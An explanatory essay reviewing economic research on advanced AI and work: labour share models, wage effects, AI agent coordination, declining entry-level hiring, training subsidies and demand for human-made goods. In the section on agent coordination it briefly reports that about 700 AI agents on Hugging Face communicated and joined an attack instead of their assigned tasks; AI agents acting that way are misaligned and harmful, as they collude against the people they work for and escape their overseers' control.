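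The estimates that Restrepo cites allow a very rough guess at the timing. The world's computers can perform at most about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would catch up in 13 to 23 years. But nobody knows whether replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, and the calculation also assumes the algorithms are ready.

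### Work that compute cannot replace

In their published *Discussion* of Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise its economic definition of AGI because it allows a rigorous debate about the effects. They describe the result as "a possible — and radical — future" and say its predictions apply to a world with both AGI and abundant compute.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the first of these conditions by supposing that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people do without thinking, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for computers, while mathematics is comparatively easy. Under Bara's assumption, people and compute multiply as in the second formula in the table, and the labour share settles above zero.

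Bara presents this as correcting an assumption that all work takes the same amount of compute to automate, but Restrepo does not assume this. They differ on whether the compute required can be infinite. This matters in Bara's own example, where physical work takes ten million times as much compute to automate as cognitive work, but still a finite amount. Compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, which cuts the labour share from 100% to 50%, and the physical work after about 92 years, which cuts it to zero.

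A ten-million-fold difference in the compute needed protects manual workers for about 80 years. If compute doubled every year, it would protect them for only 23. As long as compute keeps growing, a higher compute requirement only delays the fall.

Compute might stop growing, because chips need energy, materials and space. Bara shows that the labour share can then stay positive even if every task can be automated at a finite cost. But Restrepo cites a long-run estimate for compute of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, so the physical limit may be too remote to help anyone now alive. It is also hard to name a physical task essential to growth that no robot could ever do. A more plausible exception is work that a person has to do because buyers want a human or the law requires one.

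### When the share falls and pay does not

Forecasts for the next few years are less extreme. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. By 2030 in their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 45%.

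Even then, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that GDP is about 32% higher with AI, so a 45% labour share of the larger GDP is almost exactly equal to a 60% share of the smaller one.

But fewer people share that pay. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts unemployment in the extreme scenario at nearly 12%. If it would otherwise have been 4%, those who still have jobs earn about 9% more on average, and millions of others earn nothing. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which a government that looked only at total pay would miss.

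Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling labour share usually raises wages. They start from an identity:

hourly wage = labour share × output per hour

When machines take over more tasks, the labour share falls and output per hour of work may rise. Output rises more when there is more capital per hour of work, because more machines are available for the extra tasks. Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per hour. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries. For the United States, they calculate that a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by 2.4%. They also attribute 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

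The numbers deserve less confidence than the general idea. In a simplified form of their equation:

% rise in wages for a 1% fall in the share = labour share × ln(capital per hour) − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a labour share of 60% and $200 of capital for each hour worked in a year, the answer is 2.2%, close to the paper's estimate. But if we measure capital in thousands of dollars, $200 becomes 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and the same formula gives a 2% fall in wages. The estimate and the 16% therefore both depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

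Autor and Kausik note other limits to their result. It assumes a competitive economy. If the labour share falls because a few companies have gained the power to charge more or pay less, wages fall too. The result also concerns the average wage, which can rise while some workers become worse off. A larger share for capital also makes income less equal unless workers own more of the capital.

### When agents can work together

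The models so far add up individual tasks, but people mostly work in organisations. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, how good a worker or an AI system is at tasks such as coding, from coordination, how well it works with others. More competent workers produce more in a company of any size. Better coordination lets the company grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims use up the gains from dividing the work. In their illustrative example:

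best number of workers = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

When coordination is 0.75, roughly the human level in the example, the best company size is six. At 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 or above, a larger company is always more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI above that threshold supercooperative.

One example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders are poor at writing and the writers are poor at coding, so each produces little alone, but a balanced team has almost three times the competence of any member. The coordinators are bad at both tasks but are still paid well because they make everyone else more productive. Such teams can outperform AI that is better than the average person. Copies of a single AI model share the same weaknesses, so combining them in this way brings no gain.

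Imas and colleagues then add AI that companies can copy at a cost of 1 per copy. People could earn 0.25 by staying out of these companies.

| Economy | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.15 | 2.41 | Everyone has a job |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 | Everyone has a job |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing, but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 | Coders and writers serve a small market, and coordinators work with AI |

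When AI merely matches the average person, wages fall by between 30% and 46%, even though no jobs are lost. The price of what the companies sell also falls by about a third, so coders and writers can buy about as much of it as before, while coordinators can buy less. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment, so anyone who watches only the job figures may miss the effects.

With supercooperative AI, one giant AI company takes over any large enough market, and its cost per unit falls towards zero as it grows. This undermines Restrepo's reassurance about total pay, which assumes that a small group of workers is as productive per person as a large economy. Human companies survive in smaller markets, where an AI company cannot grow enough to use its advantage. Some coordinators lose their jobs because AI no longer needs their help.

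Job losses can also be sudden, even when AI improves smoothly. In a variant where people can earn 1 elsewhere, Imas and colleagues gradually raise AI's coordination. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85, when all-AI companies become cheaper than human ones and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

AI agents are still poor at coordination. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents made planning worse. They also count the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as a breakdown of coordination, because about 700 agents joined an attack instead of doing their assigned tasks. It was certainly a breakdown of control, but the agents had found a way to communicate and then acted together, which is also some evidence that coordination may improve quickly.

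The model is a set of scenarios with invented numbers, and its authors do not offer it as a forecast. They suggest that weak coordination helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little even though it matches or exceeds people at many tasks. Slow adoption could also explain this. The distinction matters because, if coordination is the obstacle, a technical advance could remove it in many industries at about the same time.

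### Which assumptions decide the result

The labour share tends to zero only if AI can do all bottleneck work at a finite cost and compute keeps growing faster than the human workforce. If there is one kind of bottleneck work that only people can do, they keep a substantial share of income. The harder it is to do without that work, the larger their share and the slower the economy grows. AI's progress has made the first condition much more plausible for cognitive work than for physical work. Compute is likely to keep outgrowing the workforce for years, but whether it will do so over the longer periods that matter for manual jobs is uncertain.

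Wages also depend on other assumptions. They can rise while the labour share collapses, especially if AI speeds up science, but they may fall if people must compete with AI for land and energy, if a few companies dominate, or if AI organisations become more efficient as they grow. The models give no strong reason to expect most people to become poorer than they are today, but they don't rule it out for particular workers.

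In most of the models, the need for human work also depends only on what technology can do. Korinek and Suh partly depart from this in one scenario, where society chooses to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, and wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs. Reserving a task for people has the same effect on the labour share as machines being unable to do it, but the economy gives up the output that machines could have produced.

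## What happens to skills when entry-level work is automated

Most of these models take people's skills as given. But people learn many of their skills at work, often by doing the routine tasks that agents can do most cheaply. If companies stop hiring beginners for those tasks, a profession could run short of experts years later.

### How people build skills, and who pays

Human capital is a stock that grows through schooling and practice and shrinks when people retire. Schools can teach what people have written down. Tacit knowledge, such as an auditor's sense that a set of accounts looks too tidy, is harder to put into words, and people learn it mostly by working beside someone who has it. Entry-level jobs therefore both get work done and train workers, as an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review points out.

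The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why employers are reluctant to pay for training that workers can take elsewhere. Suppose a first-year accountant does $50,000 worth of work and takes up $15,000 of a senior colleague's time. After three years she will be worth $90,000 a year to any accountancy firm. Her employer cannot recover the cost of training her by paying her less at that point, because a rival that trained nobody could hire her away. So the firm pays her only $35,000 in her first year, which means she in effect pays for her own training.

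Firms sometimes pay part of the cost of training. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argue that German companies pay for apprenticeships partly because rivals know less than the training company about an apprentice's ability and so offer lower wages.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows how automation can disrupt the exchange between beginners and experts. If an agent can do the accountant's first-year work for $5,000, her work is worth at most $5,000 to the firm, but she still takes up $15,000 of a colleague's time. To make up the difference, she would have to work for nothing and pay the firm $10,000 a year. Her later earnings might justify that, but few young people have the money, and a bank may not lend it because it cannot repossess expertise if she defaults. The firm may therefore turn her away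 even though the training is worth more than it costs.

### Fewer places to learn

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, people become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work cuts off the supply of future experts just as companies need more of them to check AI agents' work. A firm that kept hiring juniors would bear the cost alone, but its rivals could hire those juniors once they became experts.

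Skills can decline even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In Ide's model, each novice ends up as skilled as the expert they worked for. Suppose the best lawyer in town, with a skill of 100, used to train four juniors and now needs only two. The other two work for a lawyer with a skill of 60. All four have jobs, but their average skill ends up at 80 instead of 100. Output rises at first because machines do more of the routine work, but growth can slow later.

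Automation could also have the opposite effect. If it saved the best lawyer enough time to take on more cases and supervise six juniors, more people would learn from the best. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that it doesn't yet show where displaced juniors go.

### Ten years with half the intake

Imagine a profession with 1,000 experts. Each year 5% of them leave, and 50 juniors qualify to replace them. Then firms halve the number of juniors they take on:

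experts next year = 0.95 × experts this year + juniors who qualify

If juniors qualified immediately, the profession would have 799 experts after ten years and would eventually settle at 500. If training takes five years, the decline would not show at first because juniors already in training would still be qualifying.

| Years after the cut | Juniors in training | Experts, if training takes five years | Experts, if juniors qualify at once |
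|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 125 | 1,000 | 887 |
| 10 | 125 | 887 | 799 |
| 15 | 125 | 799 | 732 |

Anyone counting only experts would miss the problem for five years. If firms restored the full intake in year ten, the number of experts would still fall to 799 by year 15, because the small groups hired earlier would still be qualifying. Closing half the remaining gap would take about 14 more years.

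A smaller profession may not be a problem. If agents made each expert 3% more productive every year, the 887 experts in year ten could do as much as 1,192 could at the start. There would be a shortage if demand for expert work outgrew this capacity, or if agents turned out less capable than firms expected when they cut their intake.

### Less reason to study

A course that costs $60,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $8,000 a year takes seven and a half years to pay off, ignoring interest. A student who expects AI to take over the job within five years would be wise not to enrol. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Students, companies and governments invest less in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills less valuable. This leaves people less able to keep up and speeds their replacement.

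Expectations about which jobs AI will replace can be badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would soon read scans better than they could. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. If students had followed Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting longer for scan results. The shortage would have raised radiologists' pay and drawn students back, but training a radiologist takes about nine years after college.

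### Experts who train their replacements

AI companies pay professionals to write model answers, correct a model's mistakes and explain how they handle difficult cases. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Codifier's Curse" to describe how experts turn their experience into training data for the systems that will compete with them.

Individual experts can have good reason to help automate their work even if their profession as a whole loses. Say a company needs 100 of a country's 1,000 tax lawyers to help build a system and offers them $20,000 each. The system then lowers every tax lawyer's income by $10,000 a year. The group loses $10 million a year for a single payment of $2 million. But a lawyer who refuses forgoes $20,000 and still takes the pay cut, because someone else will accept the offer.

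The lawyers' clients get cheaper advice, but anyone thinking of studying tax law has less to gain from it.

Recorded expertise can also help beginners learn, but only if they are hired. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices gained much more than experienced workers, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best staff. Workers kept some of the improvement when the assistant was down, so they had learned something. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites this study as evidence that AI can flatten the early learning curve.

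### Agents and job postings

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence so far on agents and hiring. The researchers used records from OpenRouter, which connects users to hundreds of AI models, to measure the weekly growth in agent use. They then calculated how strongly each listed American company's share price moved with that growth, and compared the results with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 companies.

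Borri and colleagues found that companies whose shares did better when agent use grew later had slower growth in job postings. For a company one standard deviation above average on this measure, roughly the top sixth, growth in postings was 2.11% lower over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The gap was 4.73% in the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, in September 2025. They found no clear gap before the release.

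The gap depended on seniority. These estimates cover the six months after the release and allow for each company's exposure to AI in general.

| Type of job advertised | Difference in posting growth |
|---|---|
| Senior | −0.4% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Non-senior | −4.5% |
| Junior | −5.0% |
| Six or more years of experience required | +1.5% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Up to five years of experience required | −4.9% |

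Junior postings did only slightly worse than non-senior postings in general, so companies seem to have spared senior staff more than they singled out beginners. Advertised wages did not fall. The measure reflects what investors expect rather than how much any company uses agents, but companies that scored higher later mentioned AI agents more often in their official filings, which gives the measure some support.

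*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (2026), by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds job training, finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers in the first place. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

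The 1.5 million figure is sensitive to the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than assumed after 2019, even without AI, about three-quarters of the gap disappears.

### What payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers, to follow a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. A year earlier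 the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. The early years of the halved intake would look roughly like this, with fewer juniors and as many experts as before.

Other data are less consistent. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far young workers in exposed jobs fell behind other young workers, then subtracted the same gap for older workers. Employers' records for 21 states show a relative decline of about 16%. A national household survey shows a 12% decline, but this estimate drops to an imprecise 2% when every combination of occupation and state counts equally. Almost all the decline in the survey came after June 2025.

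*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. It found no effect on pay or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. However, its data ended in 2024, before agents were in wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an American study that found no overall effect and a British one in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

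Employers report a more positive picture. Kentucky Chamber Bottom Line's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they cut it. But these percentages count employers, not jobs, so deep cuts at a few large companies could outweigh single extra hires at many small ones.

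### Interest rates, recessions and other causes

American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and account for interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. Meng and Chen could not use their own data to rule out interest rates as an explanation.

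Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The payroll gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the education levels of workers in each occupation. Employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting graduates most because it is good at what they learned in college. Some of the decline in early-career hiring in government data may also have begun before ChatGPT, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

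Meng and Chen also found that young workers in the same industries fell behind by similar amounts after the recessions of 2001 (15%) and 2008–09 (18%), when AI could not have been the cause. But employment among older workers in exposed industries fell by about 7% in those periods, while this time it held steady or grew slightly.

I think AI probably explains some of the decline, because experienced workers have escaped it and the decline has kept growing as AI agents have spread. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI explains. The studies also count jobs and postings, and don't measure whether the people who missed out on those jobs have learned less.

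### Apprenticeships and subsidies

Some help for young workers would be worthwhile whatever is causing the decline. In *No-Regrets Bets*, Fain (2026) reports that the workforce researcher Rachel Lipson argues that such help makes sense even if the shock from AI turns out to be limited.

In the accountancy example, a government could make the trainee worth hiring again by paying the firm $45,000 a year, enough to cover the $10,000 loss and her old salary of $35,000. Subsidising 100,000 such places would cost $4.5 billion a year. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, already pays teaching hospitals more than $15 billion a year towards training doctors.

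One of the best trials of something like an office apprenticeship tested Year Up, an American programme that gives young adults six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often in IT or finance. Evaluators working for the federal government randomly assigned about 2,500 applicants to the programme or a control group. In the years afterwards, those offered a place earned nearly $2,000 more per quarter than the control group. The programme cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half. But those employers wanted to recruit junior staff, and the trial took place before ChatGPT. Companies that no longer need juniors would presumably contribute less, leaving the government to pay more.

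Who does the training also matters. In *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (2020), Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues compared two training schemes in an experiment with 1,700 young workers in Uganda. Vocational courses raised employment by 21% and earnings by 34%, while paying firms to train workers on the job raised employment by 14% and earnings by 20%. The firms taught more skills that were useful mainly to themselves, as Becker's theory would predict. A subsidy might therefore do more good if it required firms to teach skills that other employers recognise.

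Employers can also use training funds without helping beginners. In 2017 the British government introduced a levy on large employers, who could reclaim it to pay for apprenticeships. Apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy to about 376,000 in the year after, and employers spent much of the money on existing staff, including managers.

RAISE US may eventually provide evidence from the AI era. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million for training and incentives, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which sell the AI whose effects it hopes to soften.

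### Practice without a job

Catalini and colleagues propose that people learn by practicing on simulated cases generated by AI. A trainee auditor could examine 200 invented companies in a month, some with hidden fraud, instead of waiting years to come across a real case of fraud. The Missing Junior Loop depends on people needing routine work to gain expertise, and simulated practice would reduce that need.

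Simulators have worked well in surgery. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour and colleagues, 2002) reports a very small trial that randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to ordinary training with or without a simulator. When they later removed patients' gallbladders, those who had used the simulator were 29% faster at the dissection and made about one-sixth as many errors.

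AI can get in the way of practice if it does the work for the learner. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, though its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

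If a simulator can mark every answer reliably, AI models can usually train on it too, and they can work through millions of cases while an auditor works through 200. Simulated practice is therefore most useful for jobs that people will keep for reasons other than skill, such as clients wanting a human or the law requiring one. Trainees still have to work with an expert to learn tacit knowledge that nobody has managed to build into a simulator.

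## Goods and services valued because a person provides them

Customers may keep paying people for some work even after machines can do it equally well. Someone who bought a ticket to hear a violinist would probably feel cheated if a robot played instead, however well it played. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell calls goods and services human-intrinsic if buyers value them partly because a person provides them. If people spend enough on them, workers could keep a large share of income even if machines can do everything else.

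### Why buyers want a person

Buyers may want a person for the experience, for status, or because they trust people more than machines. Chess is an example of the first reason. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still spend more on watching humans play than computers.

In 1899, the economist Thorstein Veblen illustrated status by comparing a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy in cheap metal. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts his argument that even if the two looked identical, people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was. Part of its appeal is that it displays the owner's wealth.

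Trust matters more in services. A patient may want a human therapist because she doubts that software would notice if something were badly wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI art, cites research in which people resisted using algorithms for tasks they considered subjective and quickly abandoned algorithms after seeing them make a mistake.

Some of these reasons may last longer than others. People can come to trust machines with a good record, and Trammell thinks many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber. Handmade things confer status only while they are rare and their owners can prove they are genuine. The pleasure of watching or meeting a person could outlast both of these reasons, unless people find something they enjoy more.

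### Why spending might move towards people

In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. As farming became more productive, food took up less of people's income and they spent more on other things. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a similar shift in spending, away from whatever AI can make cheaply and toward the "relational sector", where the person is part of what the customer is buying. This sector includes performers and craftspeople, as well as teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff.

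The argument depends mainly on people becoming richer. Suppose a family earns $50,000 and spends 10% of it on restaurant meals, music lessons and shows, and then goods become cheap enough to leave it as well off as if it earned $100,000. If it still spent 10% on these things, the relational sector would grow no faster than the rest of the economy. Imas expects the family to spend a larger percentage, say 15%, because basic needs take up a smaller share of its budget. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated in 2021 that such changes in spending as incomes rise explain more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services.

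Rich households already spend roughly this way. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its work. The company later decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

Imas thinks status will keep this demand growing, because people who compare themselves with others never have enough. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. The bidders seem to have liked having something that others lacked. They were anonymous, so they were not showing off.

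High spending on schools and restaurants doesn't prove that customers would refuse a capable machine, since both employ people largely because machines cannot yet do the work. But Imas's claim is fairly modest. It allows for a fall in the labour share, as long as the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy.

### How labour's share could rise to 99%

A simple example from Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human goods could keep the labour share high. People consume a quantity K of machine-made goods and a quantity L of human-intrinsic goods, and their total benefit is:

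benefit = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here e is about 2.72. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of benefit and human goods only 1, so people in this example could live well without human goods. L stays at 1 because the amount of work each person can do is limited, while K grows as machines multiply.

Prices depend on how much people want a little more of each good, which is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human goods. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives spending, so:

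labour's share of spending = L × e^−L ÷ (L × e^−L + K × 10e^−K)

| Machine goods (K) | Value of a little more, per unit | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human goods | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine goods doubles but their price falls by a factor of about 150, so people spend far less on them. At K = 10, people spend 99% of their money on human goods but get only about 6% of their total benefit from them. Machine goods are like drinking water, which people need far more than concerts but spend little on because it is plentiful.

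This result avoids the outcome of models in which machines can do all work, where the labour share tends to zero. It also avoids the slow growth that usually comes with a human bottleneck, because machines can build more machines without human help.

The example depends on the limit of 10 units. If each doubling of machine goods added the same benefit, their price would halve each time, spending on them would not change, and labour's share would stay constant. If each doubling added more than the last, labour's share would eventually fall towards zero. The dispute is therefore about whether people will run out of uses for what machines can make.

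### Why the share may still fall

Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in the labour share but not to stop it. One reason is that things other than people will also stay scarce, including natural beaches, minerals, historical objects and clear flight paths for private jets, and their owners could collect much of the money in the example. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6% of GDP.

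Contests could also absorb a lot of machine-made goods. Suppose two companies are suing each other and each uses ten AI lawyers. If both switch to a hundred, neither is closer to winning, but a company that went back to ten would be at a disadvantage. Trammell thinks lawsuits might eventually stop absorbing money, because with enough lawyers on both sides the evidence would decide the case. But in an arms race, the larger force might keep winning no matter how large both became.

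Some wants may never be fully satisfied. A philanthropist may always find more good to do, and people may pay a lot for extra years of life. In principle, one person who kept accumulating capital for such a purpose could drive labour's share of income towards zero.

Human goods also take time to enjoy. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth $40 to someone and an evening of machine-made entertainment at home is worth $10. She would pay up to $30 for a concert ticket. If better machines raise the value of the evening at home to $50, she won't go even to a free concert. People already spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

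Perhaps Trammell's strongest reason for doubt comes from history. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their money on songs. That did not happen, partly because people invented cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace. New products raise the limit on how much people can gain from machine-made goods, and advanced AI could invent many more.

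Trammell, replying to Imas, argues that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to future spending because rich and poor households in 2026 choose from the same products, whereas households in a richer future will have new ones. Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* provides some evidence for this view. It lists air conditioning, international travel and video games as things earlier generations never imagined wanting, and suggests that AI could add virtual reality and life extension.

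Trammell therefore has the better argument about the very long run. Imas could still be right that human services will provide many jobs for decades, especially if new inventions arrive more slowly than existing goods become cheap. Trammell also does not predict that pay will fall.

### What people pay for human work

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans than for AI-generated work. Experiments with real payments have had less encouraging results.

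Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe it was by the author Jason Brown. Readers then chose how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Those who thought AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, but they offered almost the same amount of money and work. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, offers barely differed between the two groups. But everyone had already read half the story, and people might be less willing to start a story they know is by an AI.

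*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that buyers valued simple computer games designed by an AI on its own more than games by people who were paid to design them by instructing an AI coding agent. In the first of its three studies, buyers were willing to pay an average of $0.47 to play an AI's game for at least a minute instead of a basic version, and $0.37 to play a person's. A later study included games by professionals, such as graphic designers and people in the games industry, and these also did worse than the AI's.

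Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. The professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents.

That result is bad for game designers, but the study only partly tests human-intrinsic demand. An AI agent wrote the code for every game, so a person contributed only the ideas and instructions, and buyers had no relationship with the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that it might matter whether buyers and makers know each other, and that their results may not extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music.

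In some markets, people seem to pay more for things made by a person. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found that listeners liked AI songs better on average but would pay less for them after learning that AI had made them. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. Imas reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a human-made print's value by 44% but an AI-made print's by only 21%, apparently because bidders felt that an AI could always make another.

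The human premium may therefore be larger for unique objects and for music whose fans care about the performer than for games and stories that anyone can copy. None of these experiments tested nursing, teaching or childcare, which provide far more jobs than art does.

### Telling human work from machine work

Buyers are poor at recognising human work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers who did not know who had designed the games put the chance that a person had designed them at 59% for the average AI game and 58% for the average human one. Deezer, a French music streaming service, had the polling company Ipsos play two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), 97% could not tell them apart. Someone guessing at random would label all three songs correctly about one time in eight,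 so listeners may have done worse than chance.

If buyers can't tell human work from AI work, the market for human work can be destroyed even when they would pay enough to sustain it. Suppose they would pay $12 for a human-made print and $8 for an AI-made one. If half the prints on sale are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay $10 for either. An artist who needs $11 to cover her costs stops selling. As more artists leave, buyers expect more of the prints to be AI-made, and the price falls towards $8. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of second-hand cars.

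Reliable proof of origin would solve the problem, but the simplest labels depend on the seller's honesty. Under the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, American authors certify that a human wrote the text of their book. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a similar label in late November. Degen (2026) recalls in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that one of the first questions about it was how the union would check that people used it honestly. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) argues that music needs independent certification instead.

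A label also has to specify what was human. Spotify's AI Persona badge marks artists whose public identity does not appear to belong to a real person. Spotify says the badge does not cover how the music was made, so a real singer could release songs made entirely by AI without getting one. Friedrichsen and colleagues see a different gap in European law, which does not require a label on a song with AI-written lyrics if a person keeps final control of the process, so listeners who care who wrote the lyrics may not find out.

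### How Deezer labels and ranks AI music

Deezer checks the recording instead of asking the musician. Its software scans for traces, usually inaudible, that AI music generators leave in the sound, and can often identify which generator made a track. Deezer has labelled albums containing AI-generated music since June 2025. It also leaves AI tracks out of its playlists and automatic recommendations, and withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, in which bots or paid accounts play a track to collect money. In July 2026, it announced that it would also delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

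AI tracks now account for more than half of uploads on peak days, at nearly 90,000 a day, but for only 1% to 3% of streams. Streaming services usually divide royalties by share of streams, so AI's small share makes a large difference to musicians' income. If AI tracks have 2% of streams and Deezer disqualifies 85% of those as fraudulent, as it did in 2025, about 0.3% of royalties go to AI music. If recommendations raised AI's share of genuine streams to 30%, human musicians would lose about 30% of their royalties.

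Deezer attributes AI music's low share of streams to its ranking rule, but has no comparison with a similar service that recommends AI music freely. Much of this music might have found few listeners anyway. Deezer's head of research called much of it essentially spam in a 2025 interview with Michigan Public. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress how well the system works.

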